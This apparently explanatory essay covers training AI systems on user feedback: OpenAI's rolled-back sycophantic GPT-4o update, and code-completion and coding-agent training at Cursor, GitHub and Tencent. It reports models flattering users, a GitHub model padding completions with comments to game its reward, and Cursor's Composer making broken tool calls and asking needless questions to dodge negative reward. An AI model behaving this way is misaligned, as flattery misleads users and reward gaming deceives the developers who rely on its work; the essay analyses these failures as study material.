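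Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame feedback more directly. They report that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That may well be right, but the article contains no measurements either, and the flattery in GG suggests that something else also contributed. The share of the problem that came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is therefore unknown.

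It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first report, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, as if this were routine. In the second, it presents the thumbs reward as an addition in the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used ratings as a reward before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

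OpenAI has since shown that it can trace a model's habit to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". If each mention came from a separate response, a Nerdy response was about 80 times as likely as any other to mention a goblin.

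Researchers then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The words had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the material that later models learned to imitate.

Flattery is harder to study than goblins because no single word identifies it. But the same method would apply. Researchers could collect candid and flattering answers to the same prompts and check which ones the thumbs reward scores higher. OpenAI has published no such comparison for HH.

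### Why the tests did not stop the release

HH passed its offline evaluations, which covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of release testing. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, rather than the harm flattery does to well-meaning users who trust the model's answers.

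OpenAI could have tested the model for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety and policy research at OpenAI, concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was not following the company's goals. He also raises the harder question of what such tests would have shown.

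The A/B test gave a misleading result. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The measures in this test included thumbs ratings, which had also supplied one of the rewards in training. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better, so the test was not an independent check on the reward. Even if OpenAI had not used thumbs ratings in training, choosing the version that users liked best could have favoured the most flattering one.

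In its first report, OpenAI blamed a focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The return rates suggest that this remedy is weaker than it sounds, because coming back the next day is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and HH did better on that too. To detect flattery, a long-term measure would have to record something other than continued use, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month after taking it.

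Human testers came closest to stopping the release. OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls vibe checks. According to OpenAI, some of them thought HH felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing. According to the newspaper, however, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees also told the newspaper that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

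The two versions could both be true if the Slack discussion did not count as part of the formal testing. OpenAI needed a better way to identify the problem if the testers had only a vague unease, but it needed to listen to them if they had already named the problem. In both accounts, the company released HH because its metrics were good, a decision OpenAI calls "the wrong call".

Complaints started soon after the successful A/B test, perhaps because the test measured the average reaction of a small group, whereas the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. People may also have enjoyed the praise until they saw ChatGPT giving it to everybody. OpenAI has not published ratings from the days when HH was in general use, so there is no evidence that most users disliked it. The company may have withdrawn a model that its average user still preferred. If so,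 the A/B test measured approval accurately, and the mistake was to treat approval as proof of quality.

### What OpenAI promised, and what GPT-5 showed

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
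- Spot checks by experts count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings. Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI employee, welcomed the second report but argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe objects to the incentive that produces a bad model, while OpenAI's remedies mostly add chances to catch one before release. Lambert (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the affair was "far from just being a training methodology problem".

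OpenAI changed the incentive with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. It took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward in training. In the invented example with a 40% weight on thumbs, the flattering answer leads by 0.08. A flattery penalty of more than 0.08 would put the candid answer ahead again and leave the thumbs signal unchanged.

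The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better, on a fixed set of prompts likely to elicit flattery. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also scored random samples of responses from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

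These are large reductions, and the second set of figures comes from real conversations. But the comparison is with the GPT-4o of summer 2025 rather than with HH, so it does not show how bad the April update was. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to evaluate it. If the same grader produced both sets of scores, any flattery it missed would have gone unpenalized in training and uncounted in the tests.

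*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 launch, accepts that subtle flattery is a great improvement on the blatant kind, but predicts that penalising visible flattery will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. OpenAI's scores cannot show whether this is happening, because flattery that the grader missed would register as a reduction in flattery.

Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still failed to recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In the same month, OpenAI released an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The company says this work made responses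 that fell short of its standards 65 to 80% less common.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people did not want a less flattering chatbot. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. A day after the launch, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer too, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". The company said its internal tests had found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

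In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they spent. It also said that it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. Return rates, which had favoured HH in April, were now a company target. A memo accompanying Turley's announcement set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

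OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Campaigners under the name #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes other users building their own replacements.

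OpenAI says that the protesters' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A reward based on thumbs ratings changes a model's weights without anyone reviewing each lesson, whereas a complaint leads to changes only if someone at the company decides to act on it. An optional setting also lets people have a warmer chatbot without imposing it on everyone else, though its effects may still reach people who didn't choose it, as the spread of the goblins showed.

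### Ratings and release speed in 2026

OpenAI has not made clear whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update, lists information that users "provide or generate" among the company's training data. This could include ratings, but the card does not describe how OpenAI uses them.

The card describes a safer use for feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and runs new models on them. A separate model with web access then checks the answers for mistakes. OpenAI uses the reports only to choose test cases, not to grade answers, so a model cannot improve its score by pleasing users. The larger of the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than its predecessor.

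The card has no section on sycophancy, so it does not continue the series of scores that began with GPT-5. The nearest measure is a test for emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to get it to break OpenAI's policies. Sol's responses followed those policies 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a decline OpenAI does not consider significant. On a similar test for self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI made both tests deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

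OpenAI released Sol anyway, because live trials had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and said that it would investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, the company gave reassuring results from users more weight than a warning from another kind of test. The live evidence was better this time because the company was looking for harmful responses rather than asking whether people liked the model. But harmful responses to people at risk are rare, and a live trial can easily be too small to detect an increase in them.

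In 2026, ChatGPT's default model received updates in May and June before a new release replaced it in August. These updates came faster than GPT-4o's five major ones, which averaged about one every ten weeks. Even at this pace, the model is retrained in batches, because its weights stay fixed between releases. HH, the GPT-4o version rolled back in April 2025, did not learn from the ratings users gave it during its one weekend in general use. Employees read the complaints and restored an older checkpoint.

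The router introduced with GPT-5 has had a faster feedback loop. It decides whether ChatGPT's fast model or its reasoning model should answer a question. OpenAI said at launch that it trained the router continuously on signals from real use, including which responses people preferred and when they switched models themselves. Because the router does not write responses, this training can change which model answers a user without changing the models themselves.

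## Training code completion on accepted suggestions

A code-completion model gets far more feedback than a chatbot, but it also has to learn when to suggest nothing, which is often the best choice. Jain points out that the code so far sometimes doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict the programmer's next step, and a wrong guess distracts her.

### Filtering out weak suggestions

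The older remedy adds a small second model that decides when to use the completion model, which is left unchanged. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had such a filter in 2022. In *copilot internals*, Parth Thakkar describes taking apart the Copilot extension for the VS Code editor and finding the filter's weights. The filter was a logistic regression on 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension did not send a request to the completion model. This reduced both computation and interruptions, but the filter had to decide before there was a suggestion to evaluate.

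*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the filter's weights. The previous reaction had a weight of 0.997. If the feature was 1 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection, an acceptance multiplied the odds by about 2.7, so a place in the code that scored 10% after a rejection would have scored 23% after an acceptance. One rejection could therefore be enough to suppress the next suggestion.

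Thakkar could not tell what the filter had learned to predict. Jain guesses that it was the chance that a user would accept a suggestion. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reports that a later, more sophisticated filter raised the accept rate by 6% in relative terms.

Other companies still use filters. An industrial partner in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) has one called Circuit Breaker. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of a filter at JetBrains, which makes code editors. The filter examines each suggestion after the model has written it. The accept rate rose by 33 to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that programmers wrote with completion fell by 10 to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant. However, each test had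 fewer than 300 users and the share fell in all three languages, so the filter probably hid some useful suggestions.

### A reward with a threshold

Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to suggest nothing, because it already had a detailed representation of the code. Jain explains the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is

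0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing.

| Chance of acceptance | Reward from acceptances, per 100 shown | Reward from rejections | Average per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | −20 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 18.75 | −18.75 | 0 |
| 40% | 30 | −15 | +0.15 |

The same method works for any threshold c, with a reward of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one. It is safer than rewarding the accept rate, which a model could raise by showing only suggestions that are almost certain to be accepted. Under Jain's reward, ten suggestions with a 90% chance of acceptance earn a total of 6.5 on average, while a hundred with a 50% chance earn 25.

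The model never has to state its estimate of p, because the reward depends only on what the model does. Jain presumes that the model learns some internal sense of whether p exceeds the threshold.

Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility that the model will jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The simple version would give the same reward for a closing bracket as for ten lines of working code. It would also encourage the model to break up long suggestions, because one ten-line suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.25, while ten one-line suggestions with a 90% chance each have an average total reward of 6.5.

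Jain doesn't define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open-source software, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A long suggestion that a programmer accepts after checking it for eleven seconds therefore counts as rejected. The RLinf team lacked enough real users to test this, so they had a language model score the completions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. This shows that the training can raise scores from a language-model judge, which is probably more consistent than thousands of programmers.

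### Why Cursor needs fresh samples

To turn these rewards into new weights, Cursor relies on the policy gradient theorem. Write J(θ) for the average reward that a model with weights θ earns. The theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase it:

∇θ J(θ) = E[∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

As before, π is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. Here the situation is the state of the programmer's code, and the action may be to show nothing. The reward R(s, a) replaces the score Ψ, and E is an average over the states that occur in use and the actions the model itself takes in them.

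The proof starts with the average reward in any one state, which is the sum of π · R over all possible actions. A small change in the weights affects only π, and by the chain rule, ∇π = π · ∇log π. The gradient is therefore the sum of π · R · ∇log π, which is the average of R · ∇log π over the model's own actions. Cursor can estimate this average from its logs without knowing why people accept suggestions. It needs only the state, the action, the reaction, and the model's probabilities.

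An invented example shows why the estimate is biased unless the data are on-policy. In some state, the model chooses between suggestion A, which users accept 40% of the time, and suggestion B, which they accept 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.15 for A and 0.35 for B, so training should favour B. The previous checkpoint chose A 80% of the time, while the current one chooses each half the time.

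| Source of the samples | Push towards A | Push towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 |
| Previous checkpoint | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 |

The update makes B more likely when it uses samples from the current checkpoint. When it uses the old samples, it makes A more likely, because A appears four times as often in the logs and usually gets some reward. Collecting more old samples would make the update less noisy but would not correct its direction.

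Weighting the old samples by the ratio of new to old probabilities would correct the error. A's push would become 0.12 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.075, and B's would become 0.07 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.175. But reweighting can't account for suggestions the old model never made, so Cursor collects new reactions instead. At the rates Jain reports, about 25 to 33 million requests arrive during each step.

The theorem in this form also assumes that the model doesn't affect which states occur, but each suggestion influences what the programmer types next. When JetBrains tested a filter meant to block about 20% of completion requests, the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that people changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion. Fresh data capture the new mix of situations, but the formula leaves out each suggestion's effect on which situations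 arise.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

How many fewer suggestions programmers would pass over depends on the original accept rate, which Jain does not give. If it was 30%, then out of every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed, programmers accepted 300 and passed over 700. The new model would show 790 in the same period, of which they would accept 303 and pass over 487. Unwanted interruptions would fall by 30%, with no loss of accepted suggestions.

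A perfect filter on the old model's suggestions could almost have produced this result. If Cursor had hidden 21% of those suggestions, and programmers would have rejected every hidden one, the accept rate would have risen by 1/0.79 − 1, or about 27%. Real filters also hide some suggestions that programmers would have accepted. The new model probably made up for such losses with better suggestions elsewhere, unless programmers had also become more willing to accept what they saw.

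These are the company's own figures. Jain does not say whether they come from a randomised comparison, how many users they cover, or how uncertain they are. The post also gives no figures for the length of accepted suggestions or what happened to them afterwards.

GitHub has reported similar changes for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which, like Tab, predict a programmer's next change to existing code. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* gives A/B test results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column below is the product of the two changes.

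| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

After developers complained of too many suggestions, GitHub made its May release less eager, and that release is nearly identical to Cursor's. But GitHub describes training its models on recorded editing sessions and later on grades from a language model, without using live acceptances as a reward. A company can evidently get this kind of improvement without retraining every two hours. Nobody has published a test of the two approaches on the same product, so how much Cursor's frequent retraining contributed is unclear.

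### Suggestions that nobody sees

When a programmer rejects a suggestion, that is evidence it was unwelcome, but if a suggestion is never shown, there is no evidence of whether the programmer would have accepted it. Under Jain's reward, showing nothing earns 0 whether the programmer wanted no suggestion or would have accepted one immediately.

The problem gets worse as the model becomes more confident. Take a suggestion that programmers would accept 40% of the time. If the model shows it half the time, the average push towards showing it is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.0375. If the model has learned to show it only once in a thousand times, the push is about 0.00015, or 250 times weaker. Training can still correct the mistake, because policy-gradient training involves some random behaviour and Cursor has many users, but the correction will be slow. If the editor never displays suggestions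 below a certain confidence, it may not happen at all. Jain does not report how much randomness remains in the live product.

Filters have the same problem. To train a new filter without bias, JetBrains must switch off the existing one and show people the suggestions it would have hidden. De Moor and colleagues say this seriously harms the user experience, so they had much less data for training the filter that examines finished suggestions.

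De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi used evidence that was easier to collect. Their completion plugin let programmers press a key to ask for a suggestion, and the researchers treated every request as a sign that the programmer wanted one at that point, even if she then rejected it. These requests reveal some of the occasions when automatic suggestions were missing, but only for programmers who ask. Another source of evidence is the code the programmer goes on to write herself.

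### Tencent's Echo

Tencent's method, Echo, trains the model on the code that the programmer finally leaves in place. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026, *Echo*) developed it for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. They argue that programmers are responsible for making their code work, so the finished code contains knowledge that the model lacked. The model can learn to imitate that code, whereas an acceptance shows only that its suggestion was good enough.

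When the editor requests a completion, Echo records the text before the cursor (the prefix) and the text after it (the suffix), then tracks what the programmer writes between them. As long as both are still there and the cursor remains between them, Echo treats her as still writing. When she edits another file, or changes or deletes the prefix or suffix, Echo takes the text between them at that point as her version of the completion.

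For example, a programmer writes the first line of a function to calculate the area of a circle, and the model suggests multiplying the squared radius by 3.14. She replaces the number with the language's built-in value of pi, then writes a second function underneath. The text between the anchors now contains her corrected line and the whole second function, which is far more than the model should have suggested. A larger language model therefore cuts the text down to the next logical unit, in this case the corrected line, without changing the code's logic. The result must be short enough for a programmer to check in seconds.

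Another check by a language model removes examples whose extracted code doesn't fit the context, such as an empty answer where the context clearly calls for code. Tencent also discards code with syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns. It then reduces the share of very long completions and trivial ones, such as closing brackets, and increases the share of medium-length ones. It also reduces the share of text to which the model assigns very low probability, because such text is often pasted.

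Training is ordinary imitation. The loss is

−Σ log πθ(next token of the refined code | prefix, suffix, earlier tokens)

which falls as the model gives the programmer's version a higher probability. There is no reward and no need for on-policy data, because the target is the programmer's code, whichever checkpoint made the original suggestion. Echo can also learn from places where the model suggested nothing, since the editor keeps sending requests as people type by hand. This removes part of the blind spot: Echo finds out what the programmer wrote, but not whether she would have liked a suggestion at that moment.

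The model learns when to suggest nothing from examples whose correct answer is empty. In a set of 50,000 examples, Tencent got the best results with one empty example for every ten others. Adding more empty examples made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. The proportion of empty examples affects how readily the model makes suggestions, as the threshold does in Cursor's reward, but one can't tell from the proportion how likely acceptance must be before the model makes a suggestion.

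Over five months, the accept rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with Echo. The share of code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% internally and from 36.05% to 40.58% externally. Dong and colleagues do not report how many suggestions each model showed, so part of the rise in accept rate may have come from showing fewer, as it did at Cursor.

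The steady rise over five months shows the value of careful data preparation, but it does not show that each new round of user data made the model better. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. CodeBuddy's users make about 273 requests each per day, or 2.7 million in total, so the training set corresponds to less than 2% of one day's traffic. During those months, the team changed the pipeline, improving how it extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the examples.

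Dong and colleagues also do not describe a randomised comparison between the first model and the last. They used A/B tests to help choose the mixture, but the headline figures compare different months, during which the editor, the projects and the users' habits may also have changed. The external results make it less likely that the model had merely learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. In a separate experiment on Python, the model's completions overlapped more with reference code as the team increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, apart from some outliers. That suggests more data would help, although overlap with a reference is a weak test of whether code works.

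### GitHub's move away from acceptance

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest accept rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures accepted and retained characters, meaning the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. A newer completion model increased the amount of retained text by 20% and the accept rate by 12%.

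GitHub used reinforcement learning for this model too, replacing acceptance with a broader reward for code that is valid, relevant and helpful. The change removed one loophole but created another, and an early version learned to write longer completions padded with comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

For next edit suggestions, GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, because pull requests omit the intermediate steps and contain almost no examples in which the right action is to do nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and trained a model to imitate them. Imitation could teach the model what a good edit looks like but not what makes an edit bad, so the team added reinforcement learning with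 a large language model as the grader.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the latest version. The model writes eight responses for each task, and fixed rules and a language-model grader together score each one 1 or 0. These scores provide a baseline for comparing responses to the same task, which feedback from live users rarely can. The grader can also score suggestions that no user has seen, and the rules can reject an edit that would make working code fail to compile.

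Users' reactions still influence the model indirectly. Microsoft keeps a set of cases in which programmers accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or saw none. It compares the grader's verdicts with these outcomes, and a coding agent rewrites the grader's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the grader rejected 8.4% fewer good suggestions and passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. A/B tests before release also measure users' reactions. A single careless acceptance therefore has little effect on the model, but a consistent bias in what people accept can still affect the grader's verdicts.

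In the last of these tests, the new model and changes to the editor together reduced dismissed suggestions by about 10% per user, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. The amount of retained text also appeared to fall slightly, though not significantly. In another test, Microsoft kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing people suggestions they had already ignored, and dismissals fell by 22.4%. A company that trained directly on dismissals would have penalized the model for dismissals caused by the editor repeating suggestions.

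JetBrains also uses acceptance to evaluate Mellum, its completion model. *Mellum* (2025) reports the accept rate and the share of code written with completion, and describes training by imitation and DPO.

### What acceptance measures

An acceptance shows that a suggestion seemed convenient at the time, but the programmer may not have checked it yet. De Moor and colleagues cite research by Ziegler and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the accept rate and how productive programmers feel. They also cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. The trial covered AI assistance in general, not just completion, and the tools have since changed. But it shows that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a reward based on acceptance reflects that misjudgement.

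Rejections are ambiguous too. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi give the example of a suggestion that reminds the programmer of a function's name but gets the arguments wrong. She types the call herself, so the log records a failure even though the suggestion saved her from looking up the name.

Checking whether accepted code remains in the file is better than counting keystrokes. The Copilot extension was already doing this in 2022, at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after an acceptance. Because people edit what they accept, it counted a suggestion as still present if word-level changes amounted to less than half its length. Thakkar also found that the extension captured the surrounding code 30 seconds after each acceptance or rejection. He suspected that GitHub used these snapshots for training, which would make this an early method similar to Echo, but he thought 30 seconds was too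 short for users to finish editing the code.

Programmers can also keep code that is faulty or temporary. Microsoft's latest measurements count the text retained after 30 seconds and 5 minutes, which is long enough to detect a suggestion deleted at once but too short for most tests, reviews or bug reports. Echo usually tracks code for minutes to hours, but Dong and colleagues concede that the final code may be a quick hack the programmer never meant to keep. Automated tests would give more direct evidence of correctness, and GitHub runs them on candidate models before release, but most half-written code has no applicable test yet.

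Waiting longer would reveal more of these faults, but Cursor's method depends on fast feedback. It would also be hard to use the log to trace a bug that appears weeks later to a particular suggestion, because by then the programmer may have accepted hundreds of others and rewritten the code around them.

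## Training coding agents on live sessions

A completion model makes one suggestion and gets a reaction within seconds. A coding agent takes a request, such as fixing a bug, and takes many steps before it reports back. It searches the code, edits files, runs commands and reads the results. Each of these actions is a tool call, an instruction that the agent's software carries out. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The sessions average about 13 user prompts and 110 tool calls each. If the developer throws the result away, training requires working out how much each of those calls contributed to the failure, a problem known as credit assignment. Feedback also comes later than it does for a completion, and usually indirectly, through what the developer writes next or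 does with the code.

### One reward for many steps

The simplest solution is to give every step the same reward. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers describe a session as a request x, followed by the agent's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the results y₁, y₂ and so on that come back. If the session earns a reward R, the policy gradient changes the weights in proportion to

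R · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Training therefore makes every action in a successful session more likely, including mistakes that the agent later corrected, and every action in a failed session less likely, including the good ones.

These errors average out over enough sessions, because useful actions occur more often in the sessions that succeed. But that can take a lot of data. Suppose the reward is +1 for a session that succeeds and −1 for one that fails, and running the tests before finishing raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The average reward is then 0.2 higher with the tests. Individual rewards vary so much that it takes about 200 sessions with the tests and 200 without before this difference is twice its standard error. For an action that raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it takes about 20,000 of each.

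When Composer runs out of context in a long session, it summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to these summaries too, so training discourages summaries that lose important information, but only because the sessions containing them tend to fail.

In simulated training, Cursor has the model attempt each task several times to get a baseline. A live session is a single attempt, so its reward mixes the quality of the agent's work with the task's difficulty and the developer's patience.

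### Composer's five-hour cycle

Simulation is still the main way to train models like Composer. Cursor gives the model a codebase, a task and the same tools as in the product, and scores what it does. Jackson and colleagues say this works very well for code because a computer is easy to simulate. The person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate, and a model of that person's behaviour will contain errors. Training on live sessions avoids those errors because real people direct the agent.

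The cycle starts in the editor, where Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and distils them into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. It then checks the new checkpoint for significant regressions with a set of tests that includes CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and keep its data fully or almost fully on-policy.

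Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B testing with Composer 1.5, their measure of agent edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They do not give the starting rates, number of users, length of the test or margins of error. They also do not say how many rounds of training separated the two versions, or how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent.

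If the percentages are relative, the first two changes are small. Baumann and colleagues found that developers using another agent pushed back after about 46% of prompts. At that rate, a 3.13% drop would prevent about 14 complaints per 1,000 prompts. Small gains could add up if Cursor repeated them several times a day, but the post reports only one comparison.

Edits can also survive more often because the agent attempts fewer difficult ones, just as a completion model can raise its accept rate by making fewer suggestions. The post doesn't give the number of edits each version made in the test or explain the fall in latency, the largest of the three changes. The agent may have taken fewer steps or written less, and the extra speed may itself have made users happier.

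### The broken tool calls

Composer sometimes makes invalid tool calls, which the software cannot run. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. This is normal practice for malformed records, but it meant that a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but training can produce the same behaviour without any intention, because a broken call avoided the negative reward for a failed attempt.

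Take a task on which a genuine attempt has a 30% chance of success, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for an attempt is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Let p be the probability that the model makes a genuine attempt and 1 − p the probability that it makes a broken call. Suppose the model sets p through a single number z, with p = σ(z), so that raising z makes attempts more likely. When Cursor discards the broken calls, only attempts contribute to the update, and the average push on z is

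p · (−0.4) · (1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so each update makes attempts less likely. The two probabilities add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely, even though none has ever earned a reward. If each update moves z by exactly this amount, the share of attempts falls from 90% to 50% in a little over 30 updates, and to 10% after about as many more.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If each one earns −1, it pushes z upwards, and the total becomes

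p · (−0.4) · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−1) · (−p) = 0.6 · p · (1 − p)

This is always positive, so the model learns to attempt the task even though it will usually fail.

| Chance of success | Average reward for an attempt | If broken calls are discarded | If broken calls earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | Attempts become rarer | Attempts become more common |
| 50% | 0 | No change | Attempts become more common |
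| 70% | +0.4 | Attempts become more common | Attempts become more common |

The penalty for a broken call has to be large enough to make the call score worse than an attempt. If the reward for a broken call were only −0.2, it would still be higher than that of an attempt averaging −0.4. Jackson and colleagues do not give the rewards Cursor uses.

Subtracting a baseline would not have solved the problem if the baseline was an average over many tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of all tasks, so its average reward is 0.2. After subtraction, an attempt at the 30% task scores −0.6 on average, and discarding broken calls now discourages attempts at any task with less than a 60% chance of success. Only a separate baseline for each task would remove this bias.

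Cursor's Tab model learns to withhold suggestions by the same arithmetic. Cursor deliberately set the reward for withholding a suggestion to zero, whereas Composer's zero reward was a side effect of cleaning the data.

### Questions instead of edits

The second problem was harder to define because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user such questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant that "the incentive never reverses". Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

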